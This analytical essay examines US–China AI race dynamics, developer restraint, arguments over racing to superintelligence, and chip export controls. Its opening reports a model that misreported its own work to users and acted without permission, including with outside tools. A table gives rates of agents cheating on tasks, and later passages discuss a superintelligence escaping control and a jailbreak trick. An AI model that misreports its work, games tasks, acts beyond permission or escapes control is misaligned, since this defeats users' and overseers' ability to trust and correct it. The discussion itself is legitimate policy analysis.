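Competition doesn't seem to be the only thing that decides how careful developers are, since OpenAI abandoned a finished model in September 2026 despite being in a close race. The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had been due for release in October and was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two ways (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed on with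 tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn’t quite meet the bar".

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, in August while it strengthened its safeguards. Constantin puts the extra compute for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Anthropic has since delayed its next big training run.

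This restraint proves less if OpenAI sacrificed little for it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so giving up GPT-6.1 left OpenAI without a new flagship for perhaps a month. The company was also under investigation over Hugging Face, and another misbehaving model could have hurt it in court and in the market. The decision shows that a public failure can make a developer more careful even in a close race, but not what OpenAI would do if a delay meant losing for good.

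The Financial Times reported that in July, the month of the break-in, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

AI models also vary widely in how they behave. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on tasks and published results for 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026).

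**Table 7. How often agents cheated in Gray Swan's tests**

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Grok cheated more than 60 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, although their developers sell to many of the same customers. Competition evidently doesn't force every developer to the same low standard. The comparison is rough, though, because cheating also depends on a model's size, age and training. One of Google's two models cheated nearly eight times as often as the other, under the same competitive pressure.

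The pattern loosely fits the prediction that weaker teams take more risks, since xAI trails the three leaders, but five models are far too few to test it. The results also don't show whether competition makes every developer less careful. Even OpenAI's 0.8% might be lower if it had another year to work on the problem. It might also be higher without competitors, because business customers don't want an agent that fakes its results, and a developer with no competitors could ignore them.

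### What governments say they want

American leaders often talk about winning the AI race. The government called its AI strategy of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and at the launch President Trump said that America was "going to win it". On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety, agreeing to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, and reports that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

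But dominance in AI isn't the same as superintelligence. The 2025 strategy is mainly about building data centres, exporting American technology and promoting its use. Its premise is that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. The accord is officially about "Super Intelligence", but the administration uses that term to mean only AI. The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI came closer to treating such a system as a national goal, but its role is advisory. The American government does clearly support companies that are trying to build superintelligence, which a worried official in Beijing may see as much the same as pursuing it directly.

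China's official priorities are also mostly economic. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services. It aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A 2017 plan aims to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but this phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so it is hard to know whether the Politburo meant AGI.

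Chinese companies are more explicit. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a three-stage roadmap to artificial superintelligence, in which AI first learns to reason from human knowledge, then acts in the world to assist people, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu described AGI as only the beginning. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it has a commercial interest in predicting a future that needs enormous amounts of it. Still, it would be odd to dismiss the roadmap as marketing while taking similar statements from OpenAI at face value.

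Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race between the United States and China to superintelligence is partly rhetoric. He finds little evidence that the Chinese state is making an all-out attempt to build it first, and warns that Americans who act as if China were making one could bring about the race they fear.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports him. China's new five-year plan, which its legislature approved in March, continues the AI Plus programme. At a conference in Beijing in January, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He complained that serving customers used up most of their compute. One would expect less of a shortage if the government had made superintelligence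 an emergency project and were giving its best laboratories whatever they needed. However, American chip controls make the shortage harder to interpret, because they limit how many chips the government could provide.

Other evidence counts against ÓhÉigeartaigh. The conference where Lin spoke was called AGI-Next, which suggests some interest in AGI. Publicly available Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and China's government could quickly redirect its companies if it changed its mind. The lack of an announced programme also proves little, because a government that wanted a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep its programme secret. Still, ÓhÉigeartaigh seems to be right about the Chinese state, judging from the public evidence, though companies in both countries are racing.

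His warning that the rhetoric could become self-fulfilling doesn't depend on what China intends now. It resembles Mateusz's warning about a Manhattan Project for AGI. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, American promises to win give Chinese leaders a reason to race, and if China responds with more money and secrecy, the Americans have a reason to race too. It would be very hard to tell afterwards whether China had always intended to race or had reacted to the United States.

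### Races that weren't

In two famous cases from the history of nuclear weapons, people wrongly thought they were in a close race. Haydn Belfield discusses both in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay for people who worry about AI.

The physicist Leo Szilárd feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. In 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger, and he later worked on the Manhattan Project. By 1942, however, Germany had decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. The Allies found strong evidence of this in late 1944, but the project went on. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned that there was no German bomb. The Americans tested their first weapon in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had its own momentum and other purposes, including the war against Japan.

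When Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND in the late 1950s, he and his colleagues believed the Soviet Union had a large lead in long-range missiles. This "missile gap" turned out not to exist.

Szilárd's fear was reasonable when he acted on it, because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and nobody outside Germany could see how far they had got. The mistake came later, when evidence of their progress arrived and changed little. The belief in a missile gap, by contrast, was wrong from the beginning.

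Belfield chose these cases as cautionary tales, so they don't show how often fears of a race are mistaken. Such fears are sometimes correct, as the Soviet Union really was working on a hydrogen bomb when the Americans decided to build one. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since anyone can test a Chinese model on the day it comes out, whereas Szilárd could only guess at German progress. Today's uncertainty is more about unreleased models and what governments intend to do with them. The nuclear cases suggest that if the American government acts on the belief that China is racing to superintelligence, it should keep checking whether this is true and decide in advance what it would do if it weren't.

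### What people do in simulated races

Simulation games are another way to study how races might unfold. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reflect on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had eight to 12 players. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies.

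In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, such as poaching researchers or launching a cyberattack, and decides how to divide its AI research. The teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and can keep their actions secret. A facilitator then works out what happens. If a team reaches the most advanced level of AI, a dice roll usually helps decide whether that AI is safe.

In the games, companies almost always began to race when all research was public. They told governments how important safety was but often gave it a low priority internally. In most games, states competed by funding their companies or buying their services, and in a large minority they took over AI development more directly. The race often had no single winner because several teams reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. In other games, the losing side used military force to stop the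 leader from deploying its AI.

Players struggled to reach agreements and struggled even more to keep them. Those who left negotiations until the end usually failed, and some who did sign hurried agreements broke them within minutes. In one in-game example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until the necessary safety research is complete, then keeps advancing them in secret. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on strict verification, but even then the ending usually depended on dice rolls.

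The results have serious limits as evidence about real races. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided which actions succeeded and then wrote the study. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also build in much of what the players experienced. Teams have victory conditions, and companies automatically get ahead of governments that don't act early. Because the game begins with a race, observing one is less informative than it would be in a game that began without one.

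Many of the players knew a lot about AI, and at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. But about half of the sessions took place in Britain, and none of the in-person ones were in China. The Chinese leaders in these games therefore behaved largely as people in Western countries expected, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that expectation is mistaken.

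## Should one country try to get there first?

Nobody outside Beijing can rule out that China's government will one day race for superintelligence. Many Americans conclude that the United States, or at least democracies, should build it first. They argue mainly that a world dominated by an authoritarian state would be much worse than one led by democracies, and that a comfortable lead would give the leader time to make its AI safe.

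### The case for a democratic lead

Dictators have always needed other people to enforce their orders, and those people can refuse, desert or stage a coup. *Situational Awareness* describes how superintelligence could end that dependence, with robots replacing soldiers and police, and AI watching every citizen for signs of dissent. No dictatorship has been permanent so far, but one with these tools might be. Aschenbrenner wants a political system in which people can disagree and correct their mistakes, because he thinks nobody knows what the right values are. His case doesn't rest on Western values being superior.

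Aschenbrenner's argument about safety concerns the period in which AI takes over AI research. Developers might then need to stop for six months, or move much of their compute from improving AI to aligning it. A country with a two-year lead could do this, but one with a two-month lead would be too afraid of losing. He therefore wants the leader to "cash in" part of its lead for safety.

He doubts that a treaty could provide the same amount of time. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals during the Cold War, they kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a lead of a few months in AI were decisive, a country could win the race by cheating only a little.

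Aschenbrenner wants the United States to protect its laboratories from spies, build the largest data centres on its own soil and have AI companies work with the military and intelligence agencies. Once an American victory was certain, the government would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and others and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would have to accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

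The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024. MeriTalk reports that it was the top recommendation of the 32 the commission made to Congress. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for the work and the highest defence priority rating, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover and that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies. The proposal was therefore closer to a huge purchasing programme than to the secret government laboratory its name suggests.

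Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more cautious case, through two scenarios for that year. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying its models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is growing, and democracies set the rules. In the other, the United States has done too little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has also adopted AI faster, and its cheaper models run in Huawei and Alibaba data centres around the world. Anthropic expects the contest to continue, and rejects the idea that one side will cross a finish line and win for good.

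Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies to rush their releases and make governments afraid to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers currently take less care. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When an American government institute tested models with a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are about misuse and don't show that a Chinese developer would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

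### Could going faster be safer?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes differing views on whether speed itself is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. States in that position tend to assume the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962 under similar uncertainty. A shorter wait would leave less time for such mistakes. Kreps also expects AGI to help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, which might prevent wars that begin with misunderstandings.

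This argument depends on openness as well as speed. Kreps assumes that governments and companies can see each other's test results and roughly how much compute they use. But she acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, and a race makes it more tempting to keep quiet, as Anthropic did about some of METR's evidence.

The argument also depends on AGI being a long way off. Kreps expects it in 15 to 30 years, and cutting a 20-year wait to ten would remove a decade of uncertainty. If AGI is two or three years away, as some forecasters now think, going faster would save a year or two at most and leave developers less time for the testing they need to do. Miles Brundage, who argues against racing in the same collection, notes that testing time has already shrunk. Companies sometimes held finished models back for many months in the past, but by 2025 they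 typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change.

### How a race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from the same assumptions that motivate it. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Under these assumptions, a country has to avoid war, loss of control and the collapse of its own democracy to benefit from winning.

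War could come before anyone had built a superintelligence. If an American system would be able to disarm China, Chinese leaders would see the project as a threat to their country's existence and might attack its data centres. They might hope to keep the war limited, since the United States would want to avoid a nuclear exchange too. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this:

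- China doesn't realise what is at stake. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States hides its project. This would be very hard, because the project would need enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers.
- China expects to win. But this requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the technology, the United States gains little by racing, and if they can't, China has a stronger reason to attack.

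If the project survived, its owners would still have to control what they had built. An AI that could defeat any army would threaten its own country's existence if it escaped. Escape would also be more likely under the conditions that make a lead decisive. AI would have to improve too fast for rivals to copy it or attack in time, and at that speed researchers would have little chance to check whether methods that controlled one version still worked on the next.

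A controlled superintelligence would put a few people in charge of a system stronger than any military, including their own country's. They could use it to stage a coup, and Americans would have to rely on their goodwill not to. A rushed, secret project would also give the public little say in how the system was used. Even if the United States won the race, it might lose the liberal democracy it was trying to protect.

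A country has to get past all three dangers, so its overall odds can be poor even if its odds against each one are good. With an 80% chance of getting past each danger in turn, it would have a 51% chance of getting past all three.

This reasoning works best against Aschenbrenner, who expects sudden military dominance. It has less force against Anthropic, which wants a lasting lead in a contest with no end point. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish between keeping a general technological advantage and racing to superintelligence. But Anthropic's favourable scenario includes an "overwhelming AI advantage" for the United States, and Chinese officials may not find the distinction reassuring.

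If somebody is bound to win the race, one could reasonably prefer an American victory to a Chinese one. A superintelligence in American hands might end American democracy, whereas one in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party would belong to a one-party state from the start. But this preference doesn't make a race better than joint restraint.

Rejecting the assumption of a decisive advantage doesn't remove the danger of war either. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. If they wrongly believed a rival was about to gain the power to disarm them, they might attack.

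### Problems that alignment wouldn't solve

Supporters of racing often reply that alignment research will make it safe, and that this research needs the most advanced models both as test subjects and as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, raise three objections:

- **Alignment deals with only one of the dangers.** Even if AI did exactly what its operators wanted, someone could use it to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a war. Rapid disruptions could weaken society until it collapsed, and people under competitive pressure could gradually hand control to AI. Some of these things could happen long after the first AGI.
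- **Societies adapt slowly.** Passing laws, negotiating with rivals and changing institutions all take time, and better AI can speed them up only a little. Public debate also needs openness, which a race discourages.
- **Safety research depends on being able to stop.** Much of it consists of tests for dangerous abilities and hidden goals. A warning from such a test is of little use to a developer that will go ahead anyway.

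Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, since rivals could steal its models or sabotage its work. They sum up their case in a payoff table in which only the order of the numbers matters. They revise the table twice, first lowering the value of a race between two countries because of the dangers, then lowering the value of racing alone because the prize may be smaller than it looks.

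**Table 8. A country's payoff according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum**

| | Supporters' view | With the dangers added | With a smaller prize too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, racing is no longer always better than holding back, but it is never worse. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 either way. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So if it has any doubt that its rival will hold back, it should still race.

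The case for restraint therefore holds only if joint restraint is worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation would bring its own benefits, such as shared safety research and common defences against misuse. If these benefits raised the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 4, a country would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

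### What a lead would buy

Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so we can't say how big a lead would be enough. It is easier to work out how much safety work a given lead allows. Suppose two developers normally advance at the same pace along the same path, and one is six months ahead. The leader could stop advancing and work only on safety for six months before its rival caught up. Or it could put half of its effort into safety, which would halve its pace, and its rival would catch up after a year. Either way, the leader could put the equivalent of six months of its total research effort into safety before losing its lead.

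Public Chinese models are about three to seven months behind public American ones. Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead and turn a three-month lead into a three-month lag. The United States doesn't have the two-year lead he has in mind, at least among public models.

A longer lead might also be hard to keep. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Extracting them would help China stay close for as long as it can access those models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that China could gain advantages from using AI throughout its factories even if controls on training compute worked.

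How a country gains its lead also matters. Suppose a dangerous level of AI is two years away at the normal pace, and the United States reaches it in one year by racing. If China still takes two years, American researchers have a year to study very capable models before going further, which is arguably better than spending that year on weaker ones. But if China speeds up in response, both countries get there in one year and neither gains any time. Chip controls are attractive partly because slowing a rival down doesn't shorten the time available in the same way, though the rival may still respond.

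Even a large national lead might not give any one company room to slow down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are so close that whichever paused for six months would probably fall behind the other two, even if China were years behind. Anthropic's favourable scenario also has several leading laboratories, all American. They would need an agreement or a government order before they could use the country's lead to work on safety.

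It isn't clear that the government would give such an order. A comfortable lead wouldn't necessarily make governments willing to regulate, even if Anthropic is right that a close race makes them reluctant. The United States already has a huge lead in compute, yet the White House accord of September 2026 relies heavily on companies to police themselves. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because it continued without a German rival. A careful company in first place might behave better, since Anthropic has promised to delay dangerous development if it is clearly ahead, but that promise doesn't cover a country's lead.

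### Would rivals wait?

Aschenbrenner's plan is most fragile just before the United States wins. China is supposed to accept a deal at that point because it knows it can't win, but it would also know it had little time left to stop the Americans by force. Aschenbrenner recognises this and writes that the incentives for a first strike would at first be "tremendous". He hopes a generous offer would prevent one.

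China would also have to believe the offer. A country about to become too powerful to challenge can promise not to interfere with others, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards. The deal would be more credible if the United States made it while China could still retaliate. The United States could, for example, let others inspect its most powerful AI or share control of it, but it would then have to give up some of the dominance it had raced for.

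Aschenbrenner compares the deal to nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. But by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union and China already had nuclear weapons. The precedent shows that a leading power can persuade many weaker countries to go without a weapon, but not that its main rivals will wait while it builds one.

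China may already be responding to American policy. USCC's *Research* page for November 2026 includes a bulletin on proposed Chinese rules that would restrict exports of frontier AI models. The proposal may be mainly a bargaining tool, but it suggests Beijing sees these models as strategically important.

### National security and everyone's security

Advocates of an American lead often assume that whatever makes the United States safer makes the world safer. Critics who study international relations point out that one country's strength can make others feel threatened. Those countries may then build more weapons or form alliances against it, leaving everyone less secure. A lead large enough to let one country impose safety rules on the whole world would probably provoke the strongest reaction.

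Military superiority also doesn't guarantee obedience. The United States was by far the strongest power in 1998 but couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. In 2021 it left Afghanistan to the Taliban despite an overwhelming technological advantage. Supporters of seeking a lead can reply that superintelligence would be far more powerful than anything the United States had in those cases, and that many allies have been glad of American protection. Both points are fair, but countries outside the alliance would still have reason to resist, and the allies themselves might be less comfortable with a partner that no longer needed them.

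Treating AI as a national security issue is partly a political choice, and governments can decide which parts of it to treat that way. They could focus, for instance, on AI that helps people make biological weapons or on AI in nuclear command systems. If they treat every improvement in China's models as a threat, they give China a reason to do the same and make it harder to cooperate on dangers both countries face.

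National security can also be a reason for restraint. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that a threat to the survival of humanity is also a threat to the survival of every nation. But they accept that a government might still run that risk if it thought a rival was the greater danger.

### If the other side won't stop

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is the rational choice. In it, American leaders think their own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control and threatening human survival. If they don't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, and they consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. They decide to build it because a 10% risk of the worst outcome is better than a 20% risk.

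The conclusion is easy to reverse. If the American project also had more than about an 11% chance of setting off a catastrophic war, the total risk would be above 20% and the United States should hold back. It should also hold back if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance, assuming a Chinese superintelligence would have the same 10% chance of escaping. The physicist Arthur Compton weighed a similar choice during the Second World War, when scientists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

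Suppose instead that China is certain to build superintelligence whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether the United States should then race, because they think no rival is that committed and that American restraint would make China less likely to race. If racing added nothing to the danger, the United States should race, for the reason Tan gives. But racing probably adds to it. Suppose China would have a 10% chance of losing control if it worked alone, and a race would double this to 20% but guarantee an American win. Racing is then better only if extinction is less than nine times as bad as Chinese dominance. If the United States had only an even chance of winning, the limit would fall to five times.

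These numbers are invented, but they show that even if a rival is determined to race, the right choice still depends on how bad one thinks extinction is compared with living under a foreign dictatorship. People who think extinction is vastly worse should be reluctant to race, while those who think the two are about equally bad should race unless it adds a great deal of risk.

A country also has options between racing at full speed and giving up. If a decisive advantage requires a large lead, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect, the United States could prevent Chinese dominance by staying close to the front, even if it didn't get there first. It would still need to protect its models, keep its nuclear forces safe from a first strike and be able to speed up if China pulled away. This is much less dangerous than trying to build a lead that China would fear, but it would fail if takeoff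 were so fast that a lag of a few months was decisive.

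## Which inputs and actors can governments control?

A government can widen its lead in AI by slowing its rivals instead of speeding up its own development. AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled researchers and compute. Governments have concentrated on compute because it is the easiest of these to control.

### Why chips

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the standard argument for governing AI through chips. A frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips in a large, power-hungry data centre, so a big project is hard to hide. A seller can withhold a chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are information that people can copy. Officials can count chips and add up their computing power. A handful of companies also dominate several steps in chip production. A government that controls chips can therefore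 see who is able to build advanced AI, and influence which systems they build and when.

Amodei gave another reason in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. He said that someone with enough chips can "make model after model", whereas getting hold of a trained model provides only that one.

The argument for controlling chips is strongest for large projects. Officials cannot use chip sales to police a model that runs on a few machines, and the number of chips needed for any given ability keeps falling.

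### From lithography machines to data centres

**Table 9. Where governments can act in the AI chip supply chain**

| Stage | Who dominates it | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | Refuse export licences for machines, parts and repairs |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | Stop factories from making advanced chips for unapproved customers |
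| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea) | Restrict memory sales |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | License exports and require tracking |
| Servers and resale | Many companies | Make sellers check their customers and prosecute smugglers |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | License or monitor remote access |

The United States can intervene in most of these stages even when the company is foreign, because it claims authority over many products that foreign companies make with American technology.

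Restrictions near the top of the table are harder to evade. A smuggler can hide a server among other goods, but a lithography machine is enormous and needs regular maintenance from its maker. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC's transistor density at roughly half of TSMC's until at least 2030.

Memory is currently an even tighter limit. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory beside its processor, or the processor sits idle waiting for data. Chinese companies produce little of this memory, so Huawei has relied partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign supplies for its AI chips.

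### What the export controls cover

The first American controls targeted manufacturing equipment and particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted all chips that exceeded certain limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then designed a version with slower data exchange, the H800, that it could still sell to China. According to Amodei, developers found ways to train models on it. The department closed the loophole in October 2023.

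Nvidia then designed the H20, which was poor for training models but good for running them. The US government required licences for it in April 2025 and relented in July, after which China restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200 to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes it as the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for sale there.

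The H200 sales came with conditions. The rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires an independent laboratory to test each shipment before it leaves the United States. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exported chips' total computing power also can't exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States. This limit is generous, since China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. But few chips seem to have shipped at first. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) describes shipments as stuck in "regulatory limbo".

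Until November 2026, Chinese companies also had a mostly legal way around the controls. They couldn't import the best chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres abroad.

### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted this remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes.

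"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the official measure. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit of comparison. The threshold is low, given that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips by early 2025. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting work between connected data centres, because the rule counts those together.

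Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on to China.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had already missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, and the rule could delay it until 2027. On 23 November the company instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models about three or four times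 as large.

These forecasts were made within days of a new rule, and Moonshot's forecast assumes it will lose all access. Chinese companies may obtain licences, find data centre operators that ignore the rule, or use their remaining chips better. But if the forecast is right, rented chips have been a major reason Chinese models have stayed so close.

The rule also has a drawback for the United States. A Chinese company that moves from rented Nvidia chips to its own Huawei chips will have less compute, but Washington will no longer be able to cut off that compute. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he was less worried about rented chips than exported ones because the owner can cut off a renter instantly, though he still wanted to end large-scale renting before AI became too powerful.

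### The bills before Congress

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included three measures on chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) describes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their chips. The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment.

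The bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access, so a later administration couldn't simply drop the idea. McGuire, a former White House official, said negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but said it would still stop exports of several critical tools (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill's prospects look good, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful effort to remove a similar measure from that year's bill.

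Tracking could be weaker than it sounds. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version let the Commerce Department choose among methods such as checking a chip's location remotely and sending inspectors on "periodic" visits. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly argues that inspections should be unannounced, because a company that knows the date can move its chips back beforehand. The March version also gave the department up to a year to require any tracking.

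### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought compute equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's total compute and as much as xAI had at the time. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. The first adds up the cases in indictments and news reports, then allows for undetected ones. Known allegations come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half from a single case in which prosecutors accuse employees at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sells. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000. This rough agreement is reassuring, but some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence, and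 the share of smuggling that investigators detect is largely a guess.

Customs records are further evidence of this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smuggling on this scale means the controls leak badly, but it doesn't make them useless. The smuggled chips came to about 3% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's total grows at the same rate, a fixed stock of smuggled chips would fall from 3% to 1.2% of it in a year. Smugglers would have to bring in 2.5 times as much computing power every year to keep their share, and larger operations are easier to detect.

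### Why models are closer than chips

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 15%, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts it at just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting only chips that Chinese companies own and leaving out smuggled ones. Epoch's estimate from customs records is about 10% and counts all the compute that has ended up in China since 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the world's 20 million. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives 15% and forecasts little change through 2027.

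A rough calculation shows why such a large gap in compute produces a much smaller gap between models. The United States has 72% of the compute and China has 10%, so the American share is about seven times as large. If China's compute grows 2.5 times a year, it needs log 7 ÷ log 2.5, or just over two years, to reach the present American level. But developers also learn to do more with the same chips. Amodei estimated in 2025 that the cost of a model of given quality was falling about fourfold each year. If Chinese developers benefit equally, their effective compute grows tenfold a year (2.5 × 4), and they catch up to the present American level in about ten months.

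That is fairly close to the actual average lag of seven months. The calculation is crude, because part of the falling cost comes from better chips and no single developer uses a whole country's compute. But it matters for policy, because at tenfold growth, halving China's compute adds less than four months to its lag, while stopping Chinese developers from learning new methods could add more than a year.

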